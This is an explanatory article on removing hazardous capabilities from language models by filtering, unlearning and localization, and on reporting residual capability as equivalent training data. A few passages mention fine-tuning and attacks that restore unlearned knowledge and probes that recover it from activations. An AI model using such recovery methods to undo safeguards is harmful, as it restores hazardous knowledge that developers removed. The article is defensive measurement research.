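# Measuring capability removal in language models by equivalent training data

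## Three ways to remove a capability, and the question of how to report what remains

Capability removal means making a language model incompetent in one domain, such as hazardous virology, while keeping it competent in everything else. Developers attempt it because knowledge that helps one user make a vaccine can help another make a weapon, and because training a model to refuse dangerous questions leaves that knowledge in place, where a determined user may get at it. There are three ways to remove a capability. Data filtering keeps the dangerous text out of the training data. Unlearning changes a model that has already learned from that text. Localization steers what the model learns from that text into one part of the network, which the developer then deletes. Each method usually leaves some of the capability behind, and the literature has no standard unit for reporting how much.

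### Tokens, loss and the text to forget

A language model is a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers (its parameters) arranged in layers. It gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it processes a huge body of text and repeatedly predicts the next token, a short word or a fragment of a longer one. Each prediction assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The cross-entropy loss for a prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the token that came next, measured in nats. A probability of 0.5 for the correct token gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and a probability of 0.25 gives 1.39. The average loss over a whole text measures how badly the model predicts that text. A network that assigned equal probability to all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary of GPT-2, an early model, would have an average loss of 10.8 nats.

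Training lowers this number in small steps. In the forward pass, the network makes its predictions for a batch of text. In the backward pass, the backpropagation algorithm computes the gradient, which gives how much the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. The optimizer then moves every parameter a little in the direction that reduces the loss. This procedure doesn't assign subjects to particular parameters. A sentence about influenza can change any parameter in the network, so there is no obvious set of parameters to remove afterwards.

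To remove a capability, developers first have to choose text that represents it. The forget set is the data or domain in which they want the model to lose capability, and the retain set is the data on which they want to preserve its performance. For example, in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) chose medicine as the domain to forget and biology as a neighbouring domain to retain, because their models were too small to show meaningful weapons-related skill. Forget loss is the average loss on forget text held out of training, and a higher value means less capability. Developers want forget loss to be high while loss on retain text stays unchanged.

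In practice, no corpus is perfectly sorted. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) therefore splits the training data into text that a classifier confidently labels as forget, text that it confidently labels as retain, and an unlabelled remainder. The remainder contains some undetected forget text, and the removal methods differ largely in how they handle the remainder.

### Filtering, and what slips through

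A pretraining corpus holds hundreds of millions of documents, so a filter has to use little computation on each one. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a two-stage filter to remove knowledge related to biological weapons. The first stage checks each document against a list of key terms, which a language model drew up from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms go straight into the training data. The rest go to a classifier, a small language model trained on labelled examples, which scores their content, and the filter drops those that score above a threshold. Most documents never reach the classifier, so filtering takes less than one percent of the computation used to train the model. The stricter version of the filter skips the classifier and drops every document with two or more of the terms.

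Lowering the classifier's threshold removes more of the forget text, but also more harmless text. O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much. Shilov and colleagues report that the *Deep Ignorance* classifier has a precision of 44 percent, so more than half of the documents it flags are harmless, and that it still misses 2 percent of the hazardous ones.

However good its classifier, a filter that judges whole documents will miss some forget text, because that text often sits inside documents about something else and the filter must either drop the whole document or keep the passage. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, whose developers trained it on English documents that contained occasional French phrases and could still elicit basic French from it. They propose filtering by token instead. A classifier marks individual tokens as forget tokens, and training then treats them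 in one of two ways. Under loss masking, the tokens remain in the text as context, but the model gets no gradient from predicting them. Removal masks the loss too, but also replaces the tokens with a placeholder, so the model never receives them as input. Masking keeps the surrounding sentences coherent, but the model may still build up some representation of the forget tokens from reading them. Removal prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

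Token labels are finer than document labels, but a classifier still has to produce them, and good labels are expensive at this scale. The boundary of the domain is also unclear, because much of what a weapon-maker needs to know is ordinary biology. A filtered model is therefore best treated as one trained on a small, unknown amount of forget data.

### Unlearning by scrambling representations

Developers have to decide on filtering before training starts. Unlearning works on a model that already exists, and it takes far less compute than training another one. Researchers most often use Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) as the point of comparison. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced RMU along with a widely used set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) still counts RMU among the most widely used unlearning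 methods.

As text passes through a network, each layer turns it into a list of numbers, the layer's activations, which later layers use to make the prediction. RMU picks one intermediate layer and fine-tunes the model to minimize

$$\| h(x_f) - c\,u \|^2 + \alpha \, \| h(x_r) - h_0(x_r) \|^2 .$$

Here $h(x_f)$ and $h(x_r)$ are the activations on forget text and retain text, $h_0$ denotes the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, $u$ is a random direction fixed in advance, $c$ is a scale, and $\alpha$ is the weight on preserving everything else. The left-hand term pushes the activations for every forget token towards the same meaningless point, so that the later layers receive no useful information. The right-hand term keeps the activations on retain text close to their original values. Only the chosen layer and the two before it need to change.

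RMU scrambles the processing of forget text without locating where the model stores what it learned, and it leaves most of the parameters unchanged. A high forget loss afterward could mean that the knowledge is gone, or that it is still there behind a scrambled layer. Researchers therefore also test how much further training on forget text restores the capability.

### Localization

Localization tries to train a model so that a capability can be removed later. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposes doing this in the backward pass, where it multiplies the gradients by weights that depend on the data. A weight of one leaves the ordinary update unchanged and a weight of zero blocks it, so a developer can decide which parameters learn from which text. To remove a capability, Cloud and colleagues add extra neurons to some layers, train the model so that forget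 tokens mainly update those neurons, and then delete the neurons. A very short round of fine-tuning on retain data repairs the damage that the deletion does to the model's other capabilities.

Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), the variant that Shilov and colleagues developed, needs no added neurons. Each block of a standard language model contains attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward layer of hidden units, which processes each position separately. In every block, SGTM reserves 1 of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the few thousand hidden units. Their parameters are the forget parameters, and all the others are retain parameters. How SGTM trains on a text depends on the text's label.

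| Text in training | Forward pass | Forget parameters | Retain parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled forget | Whole network runs | Learn | Stay fixed |
| Labelled retain | Forget parameters set to zero | Stay fixed | Learn |
| Unlabelled | Whole network runs | Learn | Learn |

SGTM computes all the gradients on labelled forget text, then sets those of the retain parameters to zero before the optimizer updates the weights. The 2024 version blocked the signal earlier, at the activations, which distorted the gradients of the remaining parameters and still let forget text change some weights outside the forget parameters. On labelled retain text, SGTM switches the forget parameters off so that the rest of the network learns to work without them. After training, the developer permanently sets the forget parameters to zero.

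Labels good enough for this method could also be used to filter the training data, but Cloud and colleagues conjecture that the method has an advantage over filtering when some virology text is unlabelled. They call the effect absorption. Training on labelled virology text would build features in the reserved parameters that help predict virology. When the whole network then runs on an unlabelled virology passage, those features would already predict much of it well. The small remaining error would create little pressure to build the same features in the retain parameters, and any learning that does occur would tend to strengthen the existing ones. A filter would have left this passage in ordinary training, where any part of the network could learn from it. Absorption requires the reserved parameters to take part in the forward pass on unlabelled text, so it can't occur in a design that sends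 each text to its own isolated module and treats unlabelled text as harmless.

Shilov and colleagues looked for the effect by comparing how strongly unlabelled text affects each group of parameters. They found that unlabelled forget text mainly affects the reserved parameters, but it also affects the others, so some of what the model learns from it survives the deletion.

Later work keeps the same principle but implements it differently. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) gives each of several domains, including virology and cybersecurity, its own small module beside a shared core. Text from a domain always updates that domain's module and updates the core only with a set probability. A developer could then leave the virology module on for a vetted laboratory and switch it off for everyone else. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended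 Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies the idea to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Examples of unwanted behaviour update a removable set of add-on weights at double strength and do not update the retained set.

### The retrained model as a standard

*Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) gives the classical standard for judging whether a removal has worked, which is to compare it with retraining the model from scratch on the training set $D$ without a precisely specified subset, the forget set $F$. Unlearning is exact if it produces the same distribution of models as retraining, and approximate if the distance between the two distributions stays within a chosen tolerance. The standard compares distributions because training involves chance.

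This standard specifies how badly the model should do, which a test score alone does not. A model that never trained on $F$ may still answer some questions about its subject because it learned enough from other text to guess sensibly. A treated model that refuses every such question scores lower than the retrained model, so it fails to meet the standard. Localization research relies on the same comparison. Cloud and colleagues call training on filtered data a gold standard, and Roland and colleagues describe separately trained filtered models in similar terms.

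*BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning, points out that retraining a large language model is expensive, and that it may be impossible where the original data are unavailable or where nobody can trace a behaviour to particular documents. A more fundamental problem is that someone who wants a model to be useless for making weapons starts from a capability and has no list of documents to delete. For this reason, Yoon and colleagues class the WMDP questions as a test of suppressed capability and would not call that kind of removal "unlearning". Most of the field does call it that, usually without a retrained model for comparison.

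Shilov and colleagues extend the comparison with a retrained model into a scale. They train a series of ordinary models, each with the same retain data and a larger known amount of forget text than the last, and record the forget loss of each. The first model, which sees no forget text, is the retrained model of the classical definition. They then convert a treated model's forget loss into an amount of data, its equivalent exposure, which is the number of forget tokens at which ordinary training reaches the same loss. Matching on forget loss is a weaker requirement than the classical definition, since two models can have the same forget loss and still differ in what they get right. Someone also still has to decide which text counts as forget text.

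And it requires an ordinary model. Most of the experiments in this area take "ordinary" to mean compute-optimal, in the sense of *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the work that introduced a model called Chinchilla. The computation that training takes is roughly six times the number of parameters $N$ times the number of tokens $D$, so a fixed budget can go into a larger model or into more text. From over 400 training runs the Chinchilla team concluded that the two should grow in step. Their fitted formula for the loss is

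$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} ,$$

where $E$ is the loss that no amount of scale removes. As *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains, the two exponents come out nearly equal, and this keeps the best ratio of tokens to parameters almost constant at every size. With equal exponents the ratio is $(B/A)^{1/\alpha}$, and an exponent of about 0.35 with $B$ at about $2.85A$ gives the usual rule of thumb, 20 tokens per parameter.

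Released models often depart from this rule, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts Meta's LLaMA-3 8B at roughly 1,900 training tokens per parameter. The ordinary model in a removal experiment can therefore be quite different from released models.

Suppose a developer has treated a model and wants to publish a figure. "Forget loss rose by 0.4 nats" is exact and easy to measure. It means that the model now gives the right token, on a geometric average, about two thirds of the probability it gave before. But this only compares the model with the same model before treatment, so a reader can't tell whether it retains a smattering of virology or most of a degree's worth. The developer could instead report that the model retains as much knowledge of virology as an ordinary model would learn from a million tokens on the subject, which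 compares it with a model that somebody could actually train. The developer would then have to specify the ordinary model's size, its other training data and how long it trained, because different choices could change the million-token figure.

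## What loss and accuracy show when they are read directly

A developer can score a treated model directly by measuring its forget loss or by counting its correct answers on an exam in the subject. Both scores come from the treated model alone, and neither is a simple measure of how much capability is left.

### Equal steps in loss are unequal steps in capability

Shilov and colleagues compare a fall in loss from 10 to 9 with a fall from 3 to 2. Both multiply the geometric mean probability of the correct token by 2.7, but the second takes far more data and compute. Even at a loss of 9, a model is still close to random guessing, and it can get there from 10 by learning which tokens are common, which raises the probability from 0.005 percent to 0.012 percent. A model with a loss of 3 already predicts well and has learned the easy regularities, so to raise the probability from 5 percent to 14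 percent it has to learn harder things, including facts.

Equal drops in loss can require very different amounts of training compute. Shilov and colleagues fit the scaling law $\ell = \alpha C^{-\beta}$ to ordinary models, where $\ell$ is the loss and $C$ is the training compute. Under this law, lowering the loss from $\ell_1$ to $\ell_2$ multiplies the compute by $(\ell_1/\ell_2)^{1/\beta}$. With an illustrative exponent of $\beta = 0.1$, going from 10 to 9 takes 2.9 times the compute, and going from 3 to 2 takes 58 times.

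Removing a capability moves a model back along the same curve. Suppose one method raises forget loss from 2 to 3 nats, and another, applied to a weaker model, raises it from 5 to 6. Both methods raise loss by 1 nat, but on the same illustrative curve, the first sets its model back by a factor of 58 in compute and the second by a factor of 6.

Loss per token also depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Shilov and colleagues translated a collection of children's stories from English into Spanish, and the token count rose from 466 million to 718 million because the GPT-2 tokenizer was built mostly from English text and cuts Spanish words into more pieces. A rise of 0.4 nats per token therefore adds up to a different total per story in each language. The same problem arises when comparing two models with different tokenizers.

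### When deletion inflates the loss

Loss has no upper limit, so a model can score worse than one that knows nothing and guesses uniformly. Uniform guessing over GPT-2's vocabulary gives a loss of 10.8 nats per token, while a model that gives the correct token a probability of one in a billion has a loss of 20.7 nats on that token.

Deleting parameters can sharply raise forget loss, even though a very small adjustment might reverse much of the increase. In their experiment with stories, Shilov and colleagues made Spanish the forget set and English the retain set. Once the Spanish parameters are deleted, the rest of the network may assign almost no probability to Spanish tokens in any context, which makes the loss on Spanish text very high.

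They correct for this with a trained logit bias. A logit is the raw score that a network gives each token before it turns the scores into probabilities. The correction adds one trainable number $b_i$ to the logit $z_i$ of each token, 50,257 numbers in all, so that the probability of token $i$ becomes

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i + b_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j + b_j}} .$$

After the model is trained, a correction adds a bias for each token, chosen to minimize $L_{\text{forget}} + 100\,L_{\text{retain}}$. Each token's bias is the same in every context, so it can make Spanish words more likely overall but can't help predict which Spanish word comes next. The remaining loss is therefore better evidence that the model doesn't know Spanish. The weight of 100 keeps the bias from improving Spanish predictions at the expense of English, so the Spanish loss can still be somewhat inflated after the correction.

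Shilov and colleagues also apply the correction to filtered models, so the comparison between methods is fair. For simplicity, they omit it when they measure equivalent exposure. In that measurement, any inflation of the loss that is specific to deletion would make a treated model appear to have learned from fewer forget tokens than it had.

Unlearning can also inflate loss. Rathi and Radford measured a loss of 10.73 on medical text after applying RMU, close to the roughly 11.5 that uniform guessing would give with their vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens. A model trained with the medical tokens removed had a loss of only about 3.6. This filtered model is the better guide to how a model ignorant of medicine performs, so a loss far above that level is a sign of disruption rather than more forgetting. Ranking methods by forget loss would put RMU far ahead, even though its loss drops steeply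 within a few steps of fine-tuning.

### Which tokens carry the loss

Forget loss is an average over tokens, so very different patterns can produce the same value. A rise of 0.4 nats could mean that every token became slightly harder to predict, or that the loss on one token in twenty rose by 8 nats and the rest did not change. An 8-nat rise cuts a token's probability by a factor of about 3,000.

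Shilov and colleagues checked for an extreme version of the second pattern, in which a few tokens with very high losses raise the average while the model still predicts most of the subject well. They used a 254-million-parameter model that they had trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the forget set. They plotted the distribution of corrected losses over individual tokens of held-out biology articles for SGTM, two data filters and an untreated model. SGTM moved tokens towards moderately higher losses without producing a long tail of extreme values, so a few extreme tokens do not explain its high forget loss.

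A distribution of this kind doesn't identify the tokens that became harder to predict. Roland and colleagues examined this for their own modular method. They took a short definitional sentence from each of virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics and marked how much the loss on each token rose when they switched off the matching module. The loss rose on a sparse set of domain-specific tokens. Three sentences are not much evidence, but the pattern is the desired one, since a model that has lost virology should still predict "of" and "the". It is also compatible with the Wikipedia result, where technical terms could make up much of the group with moderately raised losses. If so, the average loss understates the effect on technical terms because it also includes ordinary words.

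### The floor under multiple choice

Accuracy avoids some of these problems, because an answer is either right or wrong whatever the tokenizer. The biology part of the WMDP benchmark has 1,273 public four-option questions, written by subject experts, on topics such as dual-use virology, viral vectors and reverse genetics. The questions are harmless but serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the questions test factual knowledge, and that making a weapon may require other abilities that this kind of exam doesn't measure.

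Random guessing scores 25 percent, and the test gives no information below that level. A model gets a point only when it ranks the correct option first. If leftover virology knowledge moved the correct option from last place to second on every question, accuracy would not change, so two models that both score 25 percent may know quite different amounts. A model may also score at chance because it can't handle the format. Rathi and Radford's largest models scored 23 percent on held-out multiple-choice questions before fine-tuning on 122,000 such examples and 66 percent afterward.

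The opposite error, missing a removal that worked, is as common. A model that can rule out two of the four options from general knowledge will score 50 percent without knowing any of the answers. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option gets 46 percent on WMDP's biology questions. They also gave three large models the options without the questions, and these models scored between 50 and 55 percent. Their own untreated model, which is much smaller, scored 53 percent when given the questions as well.

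They then set aside the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly from the options alone, and called the other 868 robust. Their untreated model and their two filtered models scored as follows.

| Training data | All questions | Shortcut questions | Robust questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

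The strong filter lowers the model's accuracy by 24 points on the shortcut questions and 9 on the robust ones. On both sets, it removes about half of the untreated model's margin over the 25 percent floor. A virology filter should leave test-taking tricks alone, so the drop on the shortcut questions suggests that the model was not answering them by tricks alone. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, offers a likely explanation. A model that sees only the options may pick the odd one out, but it may also infer the question and answer it, which takes some knowledge of the subject. Discarding every question that a model can answer from the options therefore also discards some that test real knowledge. The robust scores also can't show which of the two filters removes more, because the standard error with 868 questions is about 1.6 points, twice the gap between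 the filters.

Other multiple-choice tests share this problem with WMDP. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* reports that a fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter model scored 83 percent on TruthfulQA v2, a test of common misconceptions, from the answer options alone.

Guessable questions can also distort the measurement of recovery. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) examines 28 of WMDP's cybersecurity questions after unlearning and then an attack meant to restore the knowledge. The correct answer was the longest option in about half of the 21 questions on which the attack raised accuracy, and in one of the other seven. One of the questions that recovered most is about the purpose of a setting named "max_len", which is to set a maximum length. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that some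 of the apparent recovery of knowledge is a recovered ability to guess.

O'Brien and colleagues rewrote biology papers to make their content false and trained filtered models on the result. The models' test scores often rose, although the researchers had expected them to fall. False biology can't teach correct facts, so the researchers suspect that the text made the models familiar enough with biological concepts to exploit the format of the test.

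### Exams and open questions in medicine

Rathi and Radford used both loss and accuracy. Loss masking acts directly on the quantity that forget loss measures, so a high forget loss after masking is partly a direct result of the method. They therefore also tested their 1.8-billion-parameter models on MedMCQA (from Indian medical entrance exams), MedQA-USMLE (from the US medical licensing exam), and the medical categories of MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects.

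The filtered models scored near chance on MedMCQA and MedQA-USMLE. They matched the unfiltered model on science and on non-scientific subjects, though token filtering slightly lowered their biology scores. Rathi and Radford found the same pattern with a cloze version, in which the untuned model receives the question without the list of options and the option with the lowest loss is taken as its answer.

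These results also show that accuracy near chance can hide large differences between filtering methods. Token filtering beat document filtering on MedQA-USMLE and MMLU's medical questions, but Rathi and Radford report no such gap on MedMCQA, where both scored near 25 percent, which is chance. Yet when they converted forget loss into training compute, the slowdown was about 30-fold for document filtering and over 7,000-fold for token removal. Below 1.8 billion parameters, even the unfiltered models scored too low on these exams for filtering to reduce their accuracy.

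Rathi and Radford also tested the models on open questions, which have no options to eliminate. They fine-tuned the same models for conversation and asked them questions from HealthSearchQA, a set of common medical searches by members of the public. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged each answer for relevance, coherence and correctness. Token filtering made the answers much worse on all three counts, but the paper is inconsistent about how much. Its main text gives a fourfold drop in relevance and coherence and a tenfold drop in correctness, while the caption of the corresponding chart gives threefold and "up to" twentyfold. The caption's figures may be for the worst of the models, though the paper doesn't explain the difference. When a treated model gets almost nothing right, a handful of answers can double such ratios. Even so, token filtering clearly made the answers worse,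 and document filtering had the same effect more weakly. All the models did about equally well on a control set of ordinary, non-medical instructions, so token filtering had not simply made them incoherent.

The models' answers are more informative than the ratios. When asked how adults get botulism, the unfiltered model gives contaminated food and the right bacterium. The document-filtered model also gives food as the source, but attributes the disease to salmonella and fungal toxins. The model trained with loss masking attributes botulism to bullying and social media, and the one trained with token removal describes it as a kind of cell division. When asked whether lung cancer can be cured, the token-removal model answers yes, which a multiple-choice exam would mark correct, but then recommends regular lung cleaning and keeping the lung out of sunlight.

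### Does a higher loss mean a lower score?

Roland and colleagues report only loss. They acknowledge that it may not give a complete picture, but call it a strong predictor of performance on practical tasks, citing research on models trained in the ordinary way. In those models, the same training improves both loss and skill. A removal method interferes with that relationship, and nobody seems to have directly tested how well loss predicts accuracy in a removed domain.

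The existing evidence is mixed. The measures broadly agree for Rathi and Radford's filtered models. Token filtering gives higher medical loss than document filtering, lower accuracy on two of the three exams, and worse answers to open questions. The measures disagree when O'Brien and colleagues compare filtering with circuit breaking, an unlearning method that, like RMU, disrupts the activations on forget text. They used the robust multiple-choice questions and a cloze test of 1,076 questions, which scores each answer separately by its perplexity, the exponential of its average loss. Circuit breaking lowered the multiple-choice score more than filtering did, but filtering lowered the cloze score more, to chance. The cloze test is closer to a plain measurement of loss, so a developer who looked at loss could have chosen a different method from one who looked at accuracy. It seems reasonable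 to use loss as a proxy for accuracy when comparing one filter with another, but risky when comparing a filter with an unlearning method.

Both scores also depend only on what a model outputs. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, looked at the activations inside unlearned models. They trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to tell from the activations whether a text belonged to the forget set. The probe succeeded after every major unlearning method they tried, even where output-based scores suggested that the unlearning had worked. Models that shared more of this information with the original model were also more vulnerable to attacks that reconstruct the forgotten data.

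A successful probe does not show that a model has learned much about a subject, though. Rathi and Radford trained a similar probe to separate medical from non-medical tokens, and it worked almost as well on their filtered models as on the unfiltered one, even though the filtered models had learned very little medicine. The probe may have worked on them because medical vocabulary was unfamiliar to them.

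### Why raw scores are still worth reporting

Direct scores still have advantages that will be hard to match with a converted figure. They take little compute, since forget loss requires one forward pass over a held-out text and an exam of a thousand questions requires little more. A developer can score a single finished model without training any reference models. Anyone with the weights and the public WMDP questions can repeat the measurement, and disputes about it tend to concern the questions, which everyone can read.

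Accuracy is also closer to how people use models, which is to ask questions and act on the answers. A regulator can understand "no better than guessing on a medical licensing exam" without knowing what a nat is. Loss is more useful for models too small to pass any exam, because it can differ between treated and untreated models even when their exam scores don't. Shilov and colleagues relied on loss because their models could not have produced meaningful results on WMDP, and Rathi and Radford used it for every model smaller than their largest.

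## How a loss is converted into an amount of training data

Let $L(n)$ be the forget loss of a reference model, an ordinary model trained on the whole retain set plus $n$ tokens of forget text. A plot of $L(n)$ against $n$ is the calibration curve, and the equivalent exposure $n^*$ of a treated model with forget loss $\ell$ comes from reading this curve backwards:

$$L(n^*) = \ell, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n^* = L^{-1}(\ell).$$

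Finding an exact match would take too many training runs, so Shilov and colleagues interpolate between the two nearest reference models. The treated model's leakage is $n^*$ divided by the number of unlabelled forget tokens it was trained on.

Suppose the loss curve is $L(n) = 1 + 20\,n^{-0.2}$, an invented example. The 1 is the floor, the loss that remains however much forget text the model is trained on, and the exponent sets how quickly the rest shrinks. If a treated model has a forget loss of 2.0 nats, then $20\,n^{-0.2} = 1$, which gives an equivalent exposure of $n^* = 20^5$, or 3.2 million tokens. If the model was trained on 100 million unlabelled forget tokens, its leakage is 3.2 percent. A better removal method that leaves the loss at 2.5 nats reduces the equivalent exposure to about 420,000 tokens, and one that leaves it at 3.0 reduces it to 100,000. The first half-nat increase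 in loss therefore lowers the equivalent exposure by about 2.8 million tokens, and the second lowers it by about 0.3 million.

If loss always falls as training tokens increase, a higher loss always corresponds to fewer tokens. The conversion therefore never changes the ranking of two methods applied to the same model. It adds the size of the difference between them, so a developer who only wants to know which method removed more can skip it.

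### Effective data transferred

The arithmetic predates its use in capability removal. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) used it in *Scaling Laws for Transfer* to measure how much pretraining on English improves a model's performance on Python code. They trained some models on Python from scratch, and pretrained others on 24 billion characters of ordinary text before fine-tuning them on Python datasets of various sizes.

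Their definitions count characters of Python. The fine-tuning set has $D_F$ characters. The total effective data, $D_E$, is the amount of Python that a from-scratch model of the same size would need to match the fine-tuned model's loss. The difference, $D_T = D_E - D_F$, is the effective data transferred, which is the amount of Python that pretraining saved. For small fine-tuning sets they found a power law,

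$$D_T = k\,D_F^{\alpha}\,N^{\beta},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters outside the vocabulary and position tables. They fitted it for two kinds of pretraining data.

| Pretraining data | $k$ | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 19,000 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Half text, half code in other languages | 210,000 | 0.096 | 0.38 |

For a 40-million-parameter model pretrained on text and fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, the formula gives a $D_T$ of about 140 million characters, or about 470 times the fine-tuning set. Hernandez and colleagues also estimated this multiple directly from their loss curves and got about 1,000. The formula can therefore be off by a factor of two in a single case, even though it fits well across four orders of magnitude in model size.

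Equivalent exposure corresponds to $D_E$, and the forget tokens that a treated model saw correspond to $D_F$. In transfer, $D_E$ is larger than $D_F$, and the difference, $D_T$, is the amount of data that pretraining saved. A removal method should make $D_E$ much smaller than $D_F$, so that $D_T$ becomes negative. The remaining $D_E$ measures the data whose effect the method failed to remove. Hernandez and colleagues also found negative values of $D_T$, an effect they call ossification. Small models pretrained on text and then trained on a large amount of Python did worse than models trained from scratch.

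The baselines also differ. The from-scratch models were trained only on Python, so $D_E$ includes whatever the other models learned about Python from English. Reference models in a removal experiment are also trained on the retain set, so $L(0)$ already reflects anything they learned from it about the forget domain. An equivalent exposure of zero therefore means that the model's loss on virology matches that of a perfectly filtered model, which could still have learned a fair amount of virology from the retain set.

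Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023), in *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, had already used the conversion to report both gains and losses in a target language from training on other languages. For comparison, they trained 1,989 single-language models covering 252 languages, in three sizes and on up to four amounts of text. They then estimated how much target-language text a single-language model of the same size would need to match each multilingual model's performance. When the target language had only a million tokens, adding text in similar languages helped as much as adding up to 33 percent more target-language text. When it had a billion, adding a billion tokens of other languages hurt performance as much as deleting 63 percent of the target-language text for their largest models and 88 percent for their smallest. Removal methods aim to cause this kind of loss in one domain only.

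Accuracy can also be converted into an amount of training data. Le Scao and Rush (2021), in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, compared two ways of fine-tuning a 355-million-parameter model for classification. One adds a generic output layer, and the other rewrites the task as a sentence with a blank to fill in. They trained both versions on increasing amounts of data, took the area between the two accuracy curves over the range of accuracies that both reached, and divided it by the height of that range. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, rewriting the task was worth 3,506 ± 536 training examples. On WiC, a test of word meaning in context, it was worth −424.

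Le Scao and Rush point out that when you average over a range, the result depends on the scale of the accuracy axis. Giving more weight to gains near the top raised the advantage on some tasks and lowered it on others. Equivalent exposure doesn't have this problem because it matches a single loss. Nats, bits and perplexity all rank losses in the same order, so they give the same $n^*$ on a given curve.

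Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, varied the amount of pretraining, which Hernandez and colleagues had left out of their law. He took a 2.8-billion-parameter model at 15 stages of its pretraining and fine-tuned it on five datasets, in 750 runs altogether. The law he fitted is

$$L(p, f) = (A\,p^{-\alpha} + G)\,f^{-\beta} + E ,$$

where $p$ is the number of pretraining steps plus one, $f$ is the amount of fine-tuning data and $E$ is the floor. $G$ is the transfer gap, the part of the bracket that remains even with unlimited pretraining. It ranged from 0.17 for recent mathematics papers to 2.57 for a synthetic encyclopedia of fictional lives.

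To get effective data from this law, Barnett looks for the amount $f_2$ that would give a model with no pretraining the loss that a pretrained model reaches with $f_1$. Setting the two losses equal gives

$$f_2 = f_1 \left( \frac{A + G}{A\,p^{-\alpha} + G} \right)^{1/\beta} .$$

The paper prints a different expression, which doesn't follow from the equation before it. The corrected formula is also of little practical use, because it relies on the law at $p = 1$, where the model has had no pretraining. For the encyclopedia, with the largest fine-tuning sets in the study ($f = 1{,}100$), the fitted constants give a loss of about 122 nats at that point, more than ten times the loss of uniform guessing. The law describes the partly trained models well but fails for an untrained one. A calibration curve can fail in the same way outside the range of its reference models.

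### What has to stay fixed

Inverting the curve gives a single token count only if the loss keeps falling as forget text is added. If the curve has a flat stretch, a whole range of token counts corresponds to the same loss, and if it has a bump, several separate counts can. Overfitting can make the loss rise, and Chang and colleagues found that more than 20 passes through a small dataset often increased the loss on held-out text. Chance differences between training runs can also cause a small bump if neighbouring reference models differ by only a little forget text.

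The treated model's loss also has to lie within the curve's range. The model that Rathi and Radford treated with RMU had a far higher medical loss than their filtered models. Extra medical text would only lower an ordinary model's loss, so no amount of it would match the RMU model's loss, and the RMU model has no equivalent exposure. Reporting its exposure as zero would make a scrambled model look like a perfectly filtered one.

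A curve with a floor cannot convert a loss at or below that floor into an amount of training. Roland and colleagues, who convert losses into training steps, avoid this by fitting a curve with no floor, $L(s) = A\,(s + s_0)^{-\alpha}$, where $s$ is the number of steps. Every positive loss then corresponds to a value of $s$, including a loss below the baseline's final value. The shift $s_0$ keeps the loss finite at the start of training, but a loss above the curve's value at $s = 0$ converts into a negative number of steps.

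The reference models and the treated model also need the same retain data, because the value of forget text depends on the other text in the training mix. Hernandez and colleagues found that their larger text-only models predicted Python about as well as if they had trained from scratch on an amount of Python equal to 0.3 percent of the text corpus. To test whether stray Python in the corpus explained this, they added another 0.3 percent. If stray code had explained the whole effect, the equivalent amount of Python would have doubled, but it rose 4.5-fold. They concluded that most of the effect was real transfer from English. The result also implies that a character of Python mixed into English was worth about 3.5 characters of Python in training on Python alone. A reference model trained only on virology would therefore give the wrong scale for a model trained on virology and the web.

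"The same training recipe" includes the number of passes over the data. Chang and colleagues trained their single-language models for 20 passes on datasets of 1 million or 10 million tokens, 10 passes on 100 million tokens, and 2 passes on 1 billion. A million tokens on their scale therefore means a million distinct tokens, each seen 20 times, while on a scale built from single-pass models it means a million tokens seen once. Anyone publishing a figure in tokens should specify which meaning they use.

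The length of training is harder to hold fixed. Adding forget text to a constant retain set makes each run longer, unless the developer repeats some retain text to compensate. In Shilov and colleagues' story experiment, the English and Spanish sets together contain about 2.5 times as many tokens as the English set alone. If each model trains on its data once, the model given all the Spanish text also trains on about 2.5 times as many tokens as the model given none. Some of its lower Spanish loss may therefore come from being better at predicting text in general.

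Finally, the forget text in the reference runs has to resemble the text the treated model learned from. A classifier is most likely to miss unusual forget text, such as a technical passage in a news story or a forum post, whereas reference models usually get a random sample of the forget set. If a model learns less per token from the missed passages than from textbook prose, a thousand of their tokens may amount to only a few hundred on the calibration curve. Because the equivalent exposure is measured in units of typical forget text, it correctly describes what the model learned but does not estimate how many tokens got past the filter. The reference and treated models must also be tested on the same held-out text and use the same tokenizer, since both affect the loss of an otherwise identical model.

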